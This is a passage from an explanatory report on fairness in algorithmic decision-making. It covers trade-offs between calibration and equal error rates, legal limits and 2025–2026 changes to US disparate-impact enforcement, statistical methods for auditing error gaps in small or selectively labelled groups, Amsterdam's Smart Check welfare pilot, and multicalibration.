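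*Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) made a similar estimate for the Broward County defendants. It compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. Compared with detaining the 30% at highest risk, equalising false positive rates across races raised estimated violent crime by 7%, and 14% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the highest-risk rule would have released. These estimates come from past records and depend on the same arrest data as the rest of the COMPAS debate.

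### Keeping the scores calibrated

A lender that prices loans by risk may want to keep its scores calibrated while making errors as equal across groups as it can. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) measured errors by average scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, and found that calibration is generally compatible with equalising only one kind of error. They equalise it by taking a random share of the group with the better predictions and replacing each person's score with the group's base rate. This keeps the scores calibrated but makes them less informative.

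In the invented example, defaulters have an average score of 63% in group A and 53% in group B. To equalise these averages, the lender would have to replace the scores of a random 77% of the people in group A with 50%. But this would raise the average score of good borrowers in group A from 37% to 47%, while the average in group B stayed at 16%. The gap between good borrowers in the two groups would grow from 21 points to 31.

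The lender could not use the same method to close the gap between good borrowers in the two groups. Even if it replaced every score in group B with the base rate, good borrowers there would have an average score of 25%, well below the 37% average for good borrowers in group A.

The method is also hard to justify to the people whose scores the lender discards. With a cutoff of 60%, the lender would approve everyone it gave a score of 50%, including about 230 defaulters it had previously identified correctly. Pleiss and colleagues were uneasy about this, particularly in medicine, where withholding a good prediction could harm a patient. They concluded that designers of these systems should usually choose between calibration and equal error rates.

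### Changing the model

Developers can also build fairness into training. Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Constrained training looks for the model with the fewest errors among those that keep a gap below some limit ε, for example

|FPR in A − FPR in B| ≤ ε

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives a widely used way to do this. Its algorithm trains a model, checks whether the gap exceeds the limit, raises the penalty for the errors responsible and trains again. After many rounds, it combines the models into one system that picks among them at random for each case. The developer can repeat the process with different limits to see how much each one reduces accuracy. The algorithm needs data on people's groups during training, but the finished system can make decisions without it.

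A model that isn't given a person's group may still use proxies for it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) demonstrated this in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* with invented hiring data on applicants' work experience and hair length. Hair length had no bearing on the job, but women tended to have longer hair. When the researchers trained a model to hire men and women at similar rates without using sex as an input, it favoured long hair. This helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women, some of whom would have been hired under a model trained without the similar-rates requirement. The researchers argued that setting separate thresholds for men and women would be more accurate and would avoid ranking women by how feminine they look.

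Fairness constraints can also do damage within a group, and Baumann found cases in which they made some subgroups significantly worse off. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022), Baumann, Hannák and Heitz worked out the most profitable way to select people when those selected from each group must succeed at the same rate. Sometimes the most profitable strategy met this requirement by selecting the least promising members of one group and rejecting the most promising.

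A gentler option is to search for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that meets the same business need with a smaller gap between groups. Such a model often exists because many different models can be about equally accurate, which Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) call *model multiplicity*. For example, two models can each make errors on 15% of applicants, but on different people.

Suppose Ana's lender trains 200 models with different inputs, settings and random starting points. The most accurate makes errors on 15.0% of applicants, and another 30 make errors on no more than 15.2%. If the gap in false positive rates between groups ranges from 5 to 12 points across those 31 models, a lender that chose on accuracy alone might end up with a 12-point gap when a 5-point gap was available.

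The lender should expect less than the full seven-point improvement once the model is in use. The model with the smallest of 31 measured gaps was partly lucky on the test data, so the lender should measure the gap again on new applicants. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) argue that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative won't work, because nobody can be sure how a model will perform on future data, and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness. They also found mathematical and computational limits on the search for such alternatives, but considered them weak enough that companies can still search usefully.

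### When a smaller gap is cheap

The cost of narrowing a gap depends on how far the lender has to move from the decisions it would otherwise make. Ana's lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at a 20% chance of default. If it approves 100 applicants who score 21%, it expects 79 to repay and 21 to default, for a net loss equal to the profit on five repaid loans. If it approves 100 applicants who score 30%, it expects 70 to repay and 30 to default, for a net loss equal to the profit on 50 repaid loans. Approving the first group costs a tenth as much, and slightly more of its borrowers are expected to repay.

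A lender with many applicants near its cutoff can therefore reduce a gap with little loss at first, but each further reduction brings a larger loss. The invented scores of 75%, 50% and 10% were a hard case because none was near the cutoff.

In *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied several real public programmes, including mental health outreach to people who had been in jail and inspections of rental housing. Each programme could help or inspect only a limited number of people or buildings. The researchers adjusted each group's threshold so that the programme would find a similar share of the true cases in every group. This removed most of the disparities with little or no loss in the share of selections that were correct. But they equalised only one measure, and in programmes with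 limited places, so their results don't show that a bail court could equalise both error rates with as little loss of accuracy.

The impossibility results are also less restrictive when fairness only has to be approximate. If the two groups' base rates of default are 50% and 45%, a model that catches 60% of defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of good borrowers in both groups has PPVs of 85.7% and 83.1%. Few auditors would worry about that difference. Even base rates as far apart as 50% and 25% leave some room for approximate fairness.

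| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 35% |
| Positive predictive value | 85.7% | 81.3% |

All three gaps are within five points. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) searched five real datasets for models like this. Allowing small differences between groups, they found many that roughly met several supposedly incompatible definitions.

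A tolerance of five points can still allow a large relative difference between groups when the rates are low. In the table, good borrowers in group A are twice as likely to be refused as those in group B. The model also has to be accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the smaller the tolerance, the closer the base rates must be to equal, or the predictions to perfect, for a score to meet their three conditions. An auditor should therefore set the tolerance by how much harm it permits and report ratios as well as differences.

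### Legal limits on treating groups differently

American law rules out some of these remedies for loans and jobs. Using a different threshold for each race makes the decision depend on the applicant's race, which lawyers call disparate treatment. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, has expressly banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans lenders from discriminating by race or sex, among other grounds, so a lender with separate thresholds for Black and white applicants would almost certainly break it.

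Courts have sometimes been more willing to let risk scores take account of sex. Chouldechova cites early studies that found that the PCRA, the federal courts' risk score, was calibrated by race but not by sex. A score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk if women reoffend less often than men with similar records. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS to use sex because doing so made its predictions more accurate.

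Companies have more freedom when they use group data only to build or choose a model that then applies to everyone. Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that this isn't necessarily disparate treatment, because a developer who removes a source of bias before using a model takes nothing away from anyone. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had outperformed minority candidates. A company may therefore be in a better position if it compares models before scoring any applicants than if it discards results after people receive them.

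### Disparate-impact rules in 2026

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a company's policy that applies equally to everyone can still be unlawful if it harms one group disproportionately, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The company can defend the policy by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. But it can lose if the claimant shows that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need, so companies have a strong reason to look for one.

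The federal government has been abandoning this doctrine since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement (Executive Order 14281). For credit, the doctrine had been part of Regulation B, which implements ECOA, since 1977 (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*), but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it on April 22, 2026. The agency now states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The new rule also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which help disadvantaged groups to borrow.

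The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but two lawsuits are challenging it. Fair-housing and community groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed one in Washington in May. Some of the plaintiffs sell services that help lenders find and reduce bias in their models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). That business depends partly on lenders' fear of being sued. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will run until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the other lawsuit in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Both lawsuits dispute the CFPB's authority to make these changes.

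Other regulators have also changed their policies, including the Federal Trade Commission, which stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The CFPB's rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

In employment, the disparate-impact doctrine is part of Title VII, so an agency can't repeal it. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a memorandum of September 15, 2025, that required field offices to close every such investigation by the end of the month. People whose cases the agency closed received letters allowing them to sue on their own.

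In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. In its view, an employer only has to show that a hiring practice is reasonable or useful, or that it serves a valid business purpose. The EEOC also plans to rescind much of its 1978 guidance on hiring tests, the source of the 80% rule. According to the law firm Ogletree, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

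The Justice Department still accepts that a claimant can win by showing that a particular practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would have reduced it. A search among equally accurate models could provide that evidence, but a rejected applicant rarely has access to the employer's model or data. The employer can easily run the search but now has less reason to do so. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not prevent workers from bringing their own disparate-impact claims under Title VII or state law, so an employer that stops testing still risks being sued.

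## Measuring gaps in error rates when data are few or missing

An employer or lender that keeps testing its model has to judge it from a sample of cases, often a small one. The sample can show a gap in error rates by chance or miss a real one. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual audit for comparing a single number with a fixed limit, which treats a group of ten people the same as a group of 10,000.

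### Putting an interval on a gap

Before looking at results, the auditor should write down which groups she will compare and which error rate matters most. She then needs cases with known outcomes that the developer did not use to train the model. She uses these cases to calculate each group's error rate, the gap between the rates, and an interval showing how far off the estimated gap could be.

Suppose Ana's lender runs a trial in which it approves everyone, whatever their score. In group A, 50 people repay, and the model had flagged 10 of them. In group B, 75 people repay, and the model had flagged 5. The false positive rates are 20% and 6.7%, a gap of 13.3 points. If a and b are the two rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who repaid, the standard error of the gap is

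√(a(1 − a)/n₁ + b(1 − b)/n₂)

which is 6.3 points here. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 1 point to about 26. If the lender repeated the trial many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true gap. With ten times the data and the same rates (100 of 500 and 50 of 750), the interval runs from about 9 points to 17. It is only about a third as wide, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

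The relevant sample size is the number of people in the rate's denominator. To measure a gap in false negative rates to within five percentage points when both rates are near 40%, the auditor needs about 740 defaulters from each group. If a quarter of group B's applicants default, the auditor has to follow nearly 3,000 of them.

The formula is also unreliable when any of the counts is small. Ferrara and colleagues use it only when each group has at least 30 people with each result, and one count in the example is five. For smaller samples they use a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all error rates as equally likely, updates that assumption with the counts, draws many plausible pairs of rates and takes the middle 95% of the gaps between them. In the example, this method gives almost the same range as the formula, roughly 1 to 26 points.

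An interval that excludes zero is evidence of a gap, but an auditor can't conclude that a system is fair just because the interval includes zero. To show that the gap is within a tolerance of five percentage points, the auditor needs the whole interval to lie between −5 and 5. A small sample will almost never produce an interval that narrow, so a company that wants to show its system is within the tolerance has to collect enough data.

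Auditors usually make more than one comparison. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 95% level and no true gaps exist, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one false gap. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each interval extends 3.02 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The small sample's interval then runs from −6 to 33 points, which includes zero, while the larger sample's runs from 7 to 19 and still excludes it.

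### How chance exaggerates gaps

Many audits report the absolute size of a gap and ignore which group did worse. This makes chance look like bias. When two groups have the same true rate, the measured gap will favour each of them about equally often and average out to zero, but its absolute size can't average zero unless every sample gap is zero. If both groups have a true rate of p, the expected absolute gap is about

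0.8 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

When two groups share a false positive rate of 12%, chance alone produces an average measured gap of 4.7 percentage points for groups of 50 and 75 people, 1.5 points for groups of 500 and 750, and 8.2 points for two groups of 20. A model with equal false positive rates would therefore often fail a five-point limit if the auditor tested it on groups of 20.

The problem gets worse when auditors combine characteristics, for example to look at Black women over 50, because there are more groups and each has fewer people. Fairness software often summarises results across many groups as the difference between the best and worst. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such summaries, and all of them exaggerated the true differences. One of their simulations divided 5,000 people into 100 groups of 50 and gave the model the same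 80% accuracy in every group. In a sample like this, the best and worst groups will typically differ by nearly 30 percentage points by chance.

A developer misled by this may make the model less accurate for everyone to close a gap that does not exist. They may also work on the wrong gap, because a comparison of 40 language groups will tend to look worse than one of 15 age groups even when the model is equally fair on both.

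Lum and colleagues correct the exaggeration by measuring how much the groups' rates vary and subtracting the variation that chance would produce:

true variance ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

In the simulation with equal accuracy, the two terms on the right are equal on average, so the estimate averages zero, which is correct. Calculating an interval for this estimate is harder. A common method, the bootstrap, draws new samples at random from the original data and recalculates the estimate each time. But the original sample already contains chance variation, and the redrawing adds more. When the researchers ignored the variation added by redrawing, their 95% intervals never contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations with equal accuracy. When they subtracted both sources of variation, the intervals contained it more than 99% of the time in those simulations, and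 93% to 95% of the time when accuracy differed between groups.

They also tested a model that used American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences between races and between age groups in the share of high earners the model found. The corrected intervals included zero, but the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, which is too few to learn much about how well the model worked for them.

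### Judging small groups

Some groups are too small for any test to show that a model disadvantages them. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many members of a group must get the unfavourable prediction before their test can detect a disadvantage. If 30% of all people get that prediction, at least six members of a group of ten must get it. If 90% get it, the group must have at least 35 members, and in a group of 35 every member must get it. Even that result would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵) if the model treated the group like everyone else.

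Their test gives more stable results than a fixed limit does. They trained models on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data into training and test sets, and compared each group's rate of favourable predictions with everyone else's. For one small group, a ten-point limit found a violation in roughly half of the splits, while the test found none in any. On the census data, the limit also missed a gap in a large group that the test detected. However, the test found no violation for the small group because the evidence was too weak, which may not reassure that group's members.

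Auditors often drop groups with little data or merge them into an "other" category, according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). Shrinkage is a better option. It pulls each group's rate towards the average of similar groups, most strongly where data are scarcest. Suppose the average false positive rate is 12% and the auditor gives this average the weight of 25 good borrowers, three of them wrongly flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 4 of 10 good borrowers in a small group, the raw rate is 40% but the shrunken rate is (4 + 3)/(10 + 25), or 20%. A group with 400 false positives among 1,000 good borrowers has the same raw rate, but shrinkage would lower it only to 39%.

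The auditor can use the data to set the weight, with less shrinkage when groups differ a lot. *A structured regression approach* uses a related method and reports reliable estimates for groups of fewer than 25 people. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) tested a Bayesian estimate on artificial data in which one group made up 5% of cases. The Bayesian estimate outperformed both the raw estimate and the bootstrap at every sample size. Medical statisticians also use shrinkage to estimate how well a drug works in small groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites simulations in which shrinkage made estimates substantially more accurate across subgroups.

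Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can make them less accurate for a group that is unlike the others. If the model flags 40% of good borrowers in the small group, a shrunken estimate of 20% is only half the true rate. The auditor should therefore publish the raw counts too, and treat a high raw rate as a reason to collect more cases from that group. If she can check 1,000 cases across five groups, taking 200 from each will give her a much more precise estimate for the smallest group than sampling in proportion to size.

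### Outcomes nobody sees

The lender's trial was unrealistic, because lenders normally refuse the people they flag and never learn whether those people would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Courts have it too, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released.

A gap in error rates can disappear from the records when a lender refuses everyone it flags. The invented lender with 1,000 applicants in each group flags 100 of the 500 good borrowers in group A and 50 of the 750 in group B. If it refuses them all, the only good borrowers in its records will be the 400 from group A and 700 from group B that it didn't flag. An auditor who used only these records would calculate a false positive rate of 0% for both groups, when the true rates are 20% and 6.7%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo,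 2026) proves that an equal opportunity gap measured only on accepted people is always zero.

Without more information, the auditor can only give a range for each group's false positive rate. The lender refused 400 people in group A. If none of them would have repaid, the rate is 0%, and if all of them would have, it is 400 out of 800, or 50%. For group B, the range is 0% to 22%.

A common solution is to impute the missing outcomes, which means using a model to predict what the refused applicants would have done. In truth, a quarter of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid. Suppose the imputation model estimates 10% for group A and 40% for group B. The measured false positive rates are then 9% and 10%, and the gap has disappeared again. Valdrighi and colleagues give a formula for the distortion:

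measured approval rate = true approval rate × (1 − re/q)

Both approval rates are for good borrowers. Here r is the share of the group that the lender refuses, e is the average error in the imputed repayment rate of the refused, and q is the share of the whole group counted as repaying after imputation. In group A, r is 0.4, e is −0.15 and q is 0.44, so a true approval rate of 80% appears to be 91%. The formula shows that imputation distorts the approval rate most in groups the lender often refuses, which are usually the groups an auditor is most worried about.

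To predict missing outcomes well, a lender needs to see some outcomes for the kind of people it refuses. The method of Valdrighi and colleagues therefore keeps approving some risky applicants, and when it learns to predict missing outcomes, it gives extra weight to accepted people who resemble refused ones. They tested it in a simulation based on American credit scores, in which an applicant's score rose after a repaid loan and fell after a default. Four other methods learned only from accepted applicants. Three had fairness or other constraints, but all four ended with gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points between the groups' approval rates for good borrowers. The new method's gap was 3 points, compared with 5 points for a method that was given every applicant's true outcome.

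Narrowing the gap reduced the simulated lender's profit. The lender started with 1,000 units of money and averaged 1,246 under the new method, compared with about 1,625 under the four methods that left the gap open. The method's theory also requires that anyone the lender might refuse had some chance of approval in the past. A strict cutoff breaks that condition, but a version of the method that always refused the least promising applicants still kept the gap to 5 points.

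Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, simulated a lender that updated its model every quarter for ten quarters. They could control how biased the data were, and they compared five policies. One learned only from the loans it made. Three also approved some borderline applicants. Of these, one chose them at random, another by their chance of repayment, and the third by how uncertain the model's predictions were. The fifth policy counted estimated gains and losses from refused applicants as well as actual ones from accepted applicants.

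When the data contained moderate bias in the recorded outcomes, the fifth policy produced much smaller gaps without reducing profit. The three exploring policies did about as well as the one that didn't explore. When the data had no bias, the fifth policy earned slightly less. These results are encouraging, but the lender and its applicants were artificial, and the policy relied on the model's estimates for refused applicants, which can be wrong in the way the formula above describes.

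Lee and colleagues warn that exploring may also break non-discrimination law in some places, because a lender that approves borderline applicants at random can give different answers to two people with identical files. They think the harm may be unacceptable in criminal justice and employment. A lender can limit its losses by exploring just above its cutoff, where each approval costs it little, but it then learns little about applicants who score 60%.

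Even when outcomes arrive, they come late and accumulate slowly for small groups. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies how an organisation can choose among several models while using them on real cases. The paper gives a bound on the loss incurred while learning which model is fairest. Part of that bound is proportional to one over the square root of the smallest group's share of cases, so it is five times as large when the group makes up 1% of cases as when it makes up 25%.

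### How the auditor's choices move the result

An uncertainty interval around a gap in error rates accounts for sampling variation, but not for the analyst's decisions about how to split the data, handle missing values, set the threshold and define the groups. Each decision can be reasonable and still change the gap.

Multiverse analysis, which psychologists introduced in 2016, deals with this by running every reasonable combination of analysis choices. If an auditor considers three thresholds, four ways to split the data, three treatments of missing values and two ways to group applicants by ethnicity, she has 72 analyses. She reports the gap from all of them, so a reader can see whether it is always near 10 points or ranges from 2 to 15. She can also work out which choices cause most of the variation.

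*Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness* (Broden, Simson and Kern, 2026) describes earlier work by Simson and colleagues in which models with similar accuracy had dramatically different fairness results. Two of the most influential choices were how to split the data and where to set the threshold. Broden and colleagues built 900 versions of a system that predicts long-term unemployment from German records, and found that such choices also affect how uncertain the predictions are for different groups. They warn of "fairness hacking", in which a developer tries many versions and reports the one that looks best. Writing the analysis plan in advance makes this harder, as does requiring the developer to publish the full range of results.

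*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) measured gaps between men and women in a model that predicted people's occupations. With samples of 10,000 or 20,000 people, the gap for surgeons sometimes changed direction from one sample to the next. Even with 10,000 people, the model predicted only 41 surgeons in the test data.

Training adds more randomness, because many algorithms process the data in random order and produce a slightly different model each time. Roy and Mohapatra (2026), in *Fairness Uncertainty Quantification*, developed intervals that account for this randomness. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, recommend resampling the data and retraining the model many times, then counting how often it breaches the fairness limit. An auditor checking one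 finished model can ignore the randomness of training, but a lender that retrains every quarter can't, because next quarter's model may have a different gap.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model ran into most of these problems. The city wanted an algorithm, Smart Check, to select welfare applications to investigate. It hoped to find more errors than its caseworkers did while investigating fewer people. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, and the city ran the journalists' tests on its own data and gave them the totals.

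Amsterdam's welfare model used 15 facts about each applicant and left out sex, nationality and age. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The training data had selective labels because the city had no findings on people it had never investigated. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the label was partly subjective.

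The city measured fairness with the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number of people in the group. The false positive rate instead divides by only the people in the group who had nothing to investigate. The first model's fairness looked different under the two measures.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
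| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The city's measure, the false positive share, showed that non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, while the false positive rate showed that they were 70% more likely. The two differ because the false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with nothing to investigate, which was 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch applicants. The city's measure has a practical advantage because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flags. But if the city had made the false positive shares equal, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones.

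The city tested the first model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts checked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The city then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating and more to the other non-Western applicants. It did the reverse for Western applicants. In new tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

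From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reversed.

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in live use | Dutch | Women |

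Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low because problems were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher threshold would have led to fewer wrongful investigations, but the low threshold does not obviously explain why the bias changed direction.

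Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the 1,600 applications came from equal numbers of men and women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men and 17.1% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The 95% interval on that gap would run from −0.4 to 6.6 percentage points. From a pilot of this size, the city could not reliably tell a fair model from one with a moderate bias against women. It could learn even less about migrant women. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned the city that reweighting might not protect them.

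The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the same pace, the extra cases would have cut the interval to less than half its width, but more people would have been wrongly investigated. The city could have avoided that by running the model alongside its caseworkers without acting on its flags, and checking a random sample of all applications, flagged or not. Instead it ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The work went back to the caseworkers, who had their own bias against women and Dutch applicants. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

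## Checking whether a model's uncertainty is equally reliable for every group

Amsterdam's audit counted wrong flags, but many organisations also use a model's underlying probability estimates to price loans or choose which cases a person should review. Those estimates can be accurate for one group and misleading for another.

### Calibration in each group

Suppose Ana's lender again runs a trial in which it lends to everyone, then looks at applicants who scored 30%. In group A, 30% of them default, as the score predicts, but in group B, 42% do. If 1,900 of these applicants are in group A and 100 are in group B, 612 of the 2,000 default. That is 30.6%, so the scores look almost accurate when both groups are checked together.

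Chance is an unlikely explanation. If group B's true rate were 30%, about 95% of samples of 100 people would contain between 21 and 39 defaults. The evidence is weaker if the auditor checked many scores and groups before finding this result.

A lender with a cutoff of 40% would approve these applicants from group B even though their real risk is above the cutoff, and more of them would end up with loans they can't repay. If the score were used to decide who got extra medical care, the same error would deny care to people who qualified for it.

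The error also affects entropy, because entropy depends only on the score. Suppose the model understates group B's risk at a score of 30% but overstates it at a score of 40%.

| Score | Real default rate in group B | Entropy of the score | Entropy of the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 0.88 bits | 0.98 bits |
| 40% | 25% | 0.97 bits | 0.81 bits |

If the lender sends every case above 0.9 bits to a loan officer, the officer never sees the people in the first row, whose outcomes are nearly as likely to go one way as the other, but sees those in the second row, who are more predictable than their scores suggest. Sargeant and colleagues point out that errors like these can look like real uncertainty about a group, even though they are modelling failures that the lender could correct.

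The simplest correction is to recalibrate each group separately. Using outcomes held out from training, the lender finds that a score of 30% corresponds to an actual rate of 42% in group B, and replaces that group's 30% with 42%. Isotonic regression corrects the whole range of scores this way, without ever giving a higher original score a lower corrected one. To estimate group B's rate at a single score to within five percentage points, the lender needs about 375 people from group B with that score. The lender also has to use each applicant's group to calculate the score, which for race raises the same legal problem as separate thresholds.

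### Overlapping groups

Recalibrating scores separately for each group stops working when groups overlap. Suppose that, based on the data, a score of 30% should be raised to 42% for group B but lowered to 25% for people over 60. A 65-year-old in group B can't have both scores. The lender could treat every combination of characteristics as its own group, but ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, most of them with few people.

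Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires one set of scores to be calibrated for many overlapping groups at once. For every group g on a list, it requires

Σ over scores v of |average of (in g) × (score is v) × (v − outcome)| ≤ ε

Each of the two brackets is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, and ε is the permitted error. The original algorithm searches for a group and a score where the average outcome differs from the score, corrects those scores, and repeats until it finds no more violations.

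This definition can make a large error for a small group look small, because it averages the error over the whole population. If a group makes up 1% of applicants and all its scores are 12 points too low, its measured error is only 0.12 points, so the model could still meet a limit of one point. An auditor should therefore also calculate the average error within the group.

A stricter limit on calibration error requires much more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of cases needed grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, when the list of groups can grow as the limit tightens. For overall calibration, or for a small fixed list of groups, it grows as 1/ε². Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues,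 2026) proves that the number grows as 1/ε⁴ if the model must also predict the variance of an outcome correctly for every group. These are worst-case results, and real data may be easier.

Checking an existing model can be harder than training a new one. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) studies collections with too many groups to list, such as every group that a small decision tree can describe. For some of these collections, an efficient algorithm can train a multicalibrated model, but estimating an existing model's multicalibration error is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt one exists. A regulator with a list of 50 groups avoids this problem by checking each one.

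Multicalibration is often unnecessary for the kind of data lenders hold. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets, including credit defaults and mortgages, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. They measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group. Here are their results for two types of model on MEPS, a medical dataset, with errors in percentage points.

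| Correction | Neural network | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 28.7 |
| Isotonic regression on everyone | 8.9 | 12.2 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Newer multicalibration algorithm | 7.6 | 15.5 |

The neural network was already well calibrated overall, and no correction improved it by a statistically significant amount. Naive Bayes, a simple method that tends to give extreme probabilities, improved greatly, but isotonic regression achieved most of that improvement without using group data. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also reports that ordinary models trained on tabular data often have only small violations.

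On the mortgage data, however, multicalibration reduced the worst group's error by three to seven points for several models. But the algorithms need cases held back from training, and the data split that gave the neural network its best calibration on the mortgage data also made it about two percentage points less accurate. The gains were larger on images and text, where data were plentiful. In one test on medical images, the worst group's error fell from seven points to two.

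Checking reliability by group also requires someone to choose the groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models and that needs only a list of characteristics, such as age and country. It trains decision trees on these characteristics and the model's own score to find combinations where the score is wrong. It then corrects the scores and repeats the process until results on held-out cases stop improving. In live tests, it beat a standard overall recalibration method on 24 of 27 models. It also reduced overall calibration error in 86% of more than 120 other models. These figures measure performance across all users, so they don't show how much any protected group gained.

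A lender should therefore first measure the calibration error in each group, then try isotonic regression. It should use multicalibration only if large errors remain and it can set aside many cases for it.

### Why a model is less accurate for one group

A model can be calibrated for two groups and still make many more errors in one of them. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's error rate into three parts. They imagine training many models on different samples of the same kind of data and taking the majority prediction for each person.

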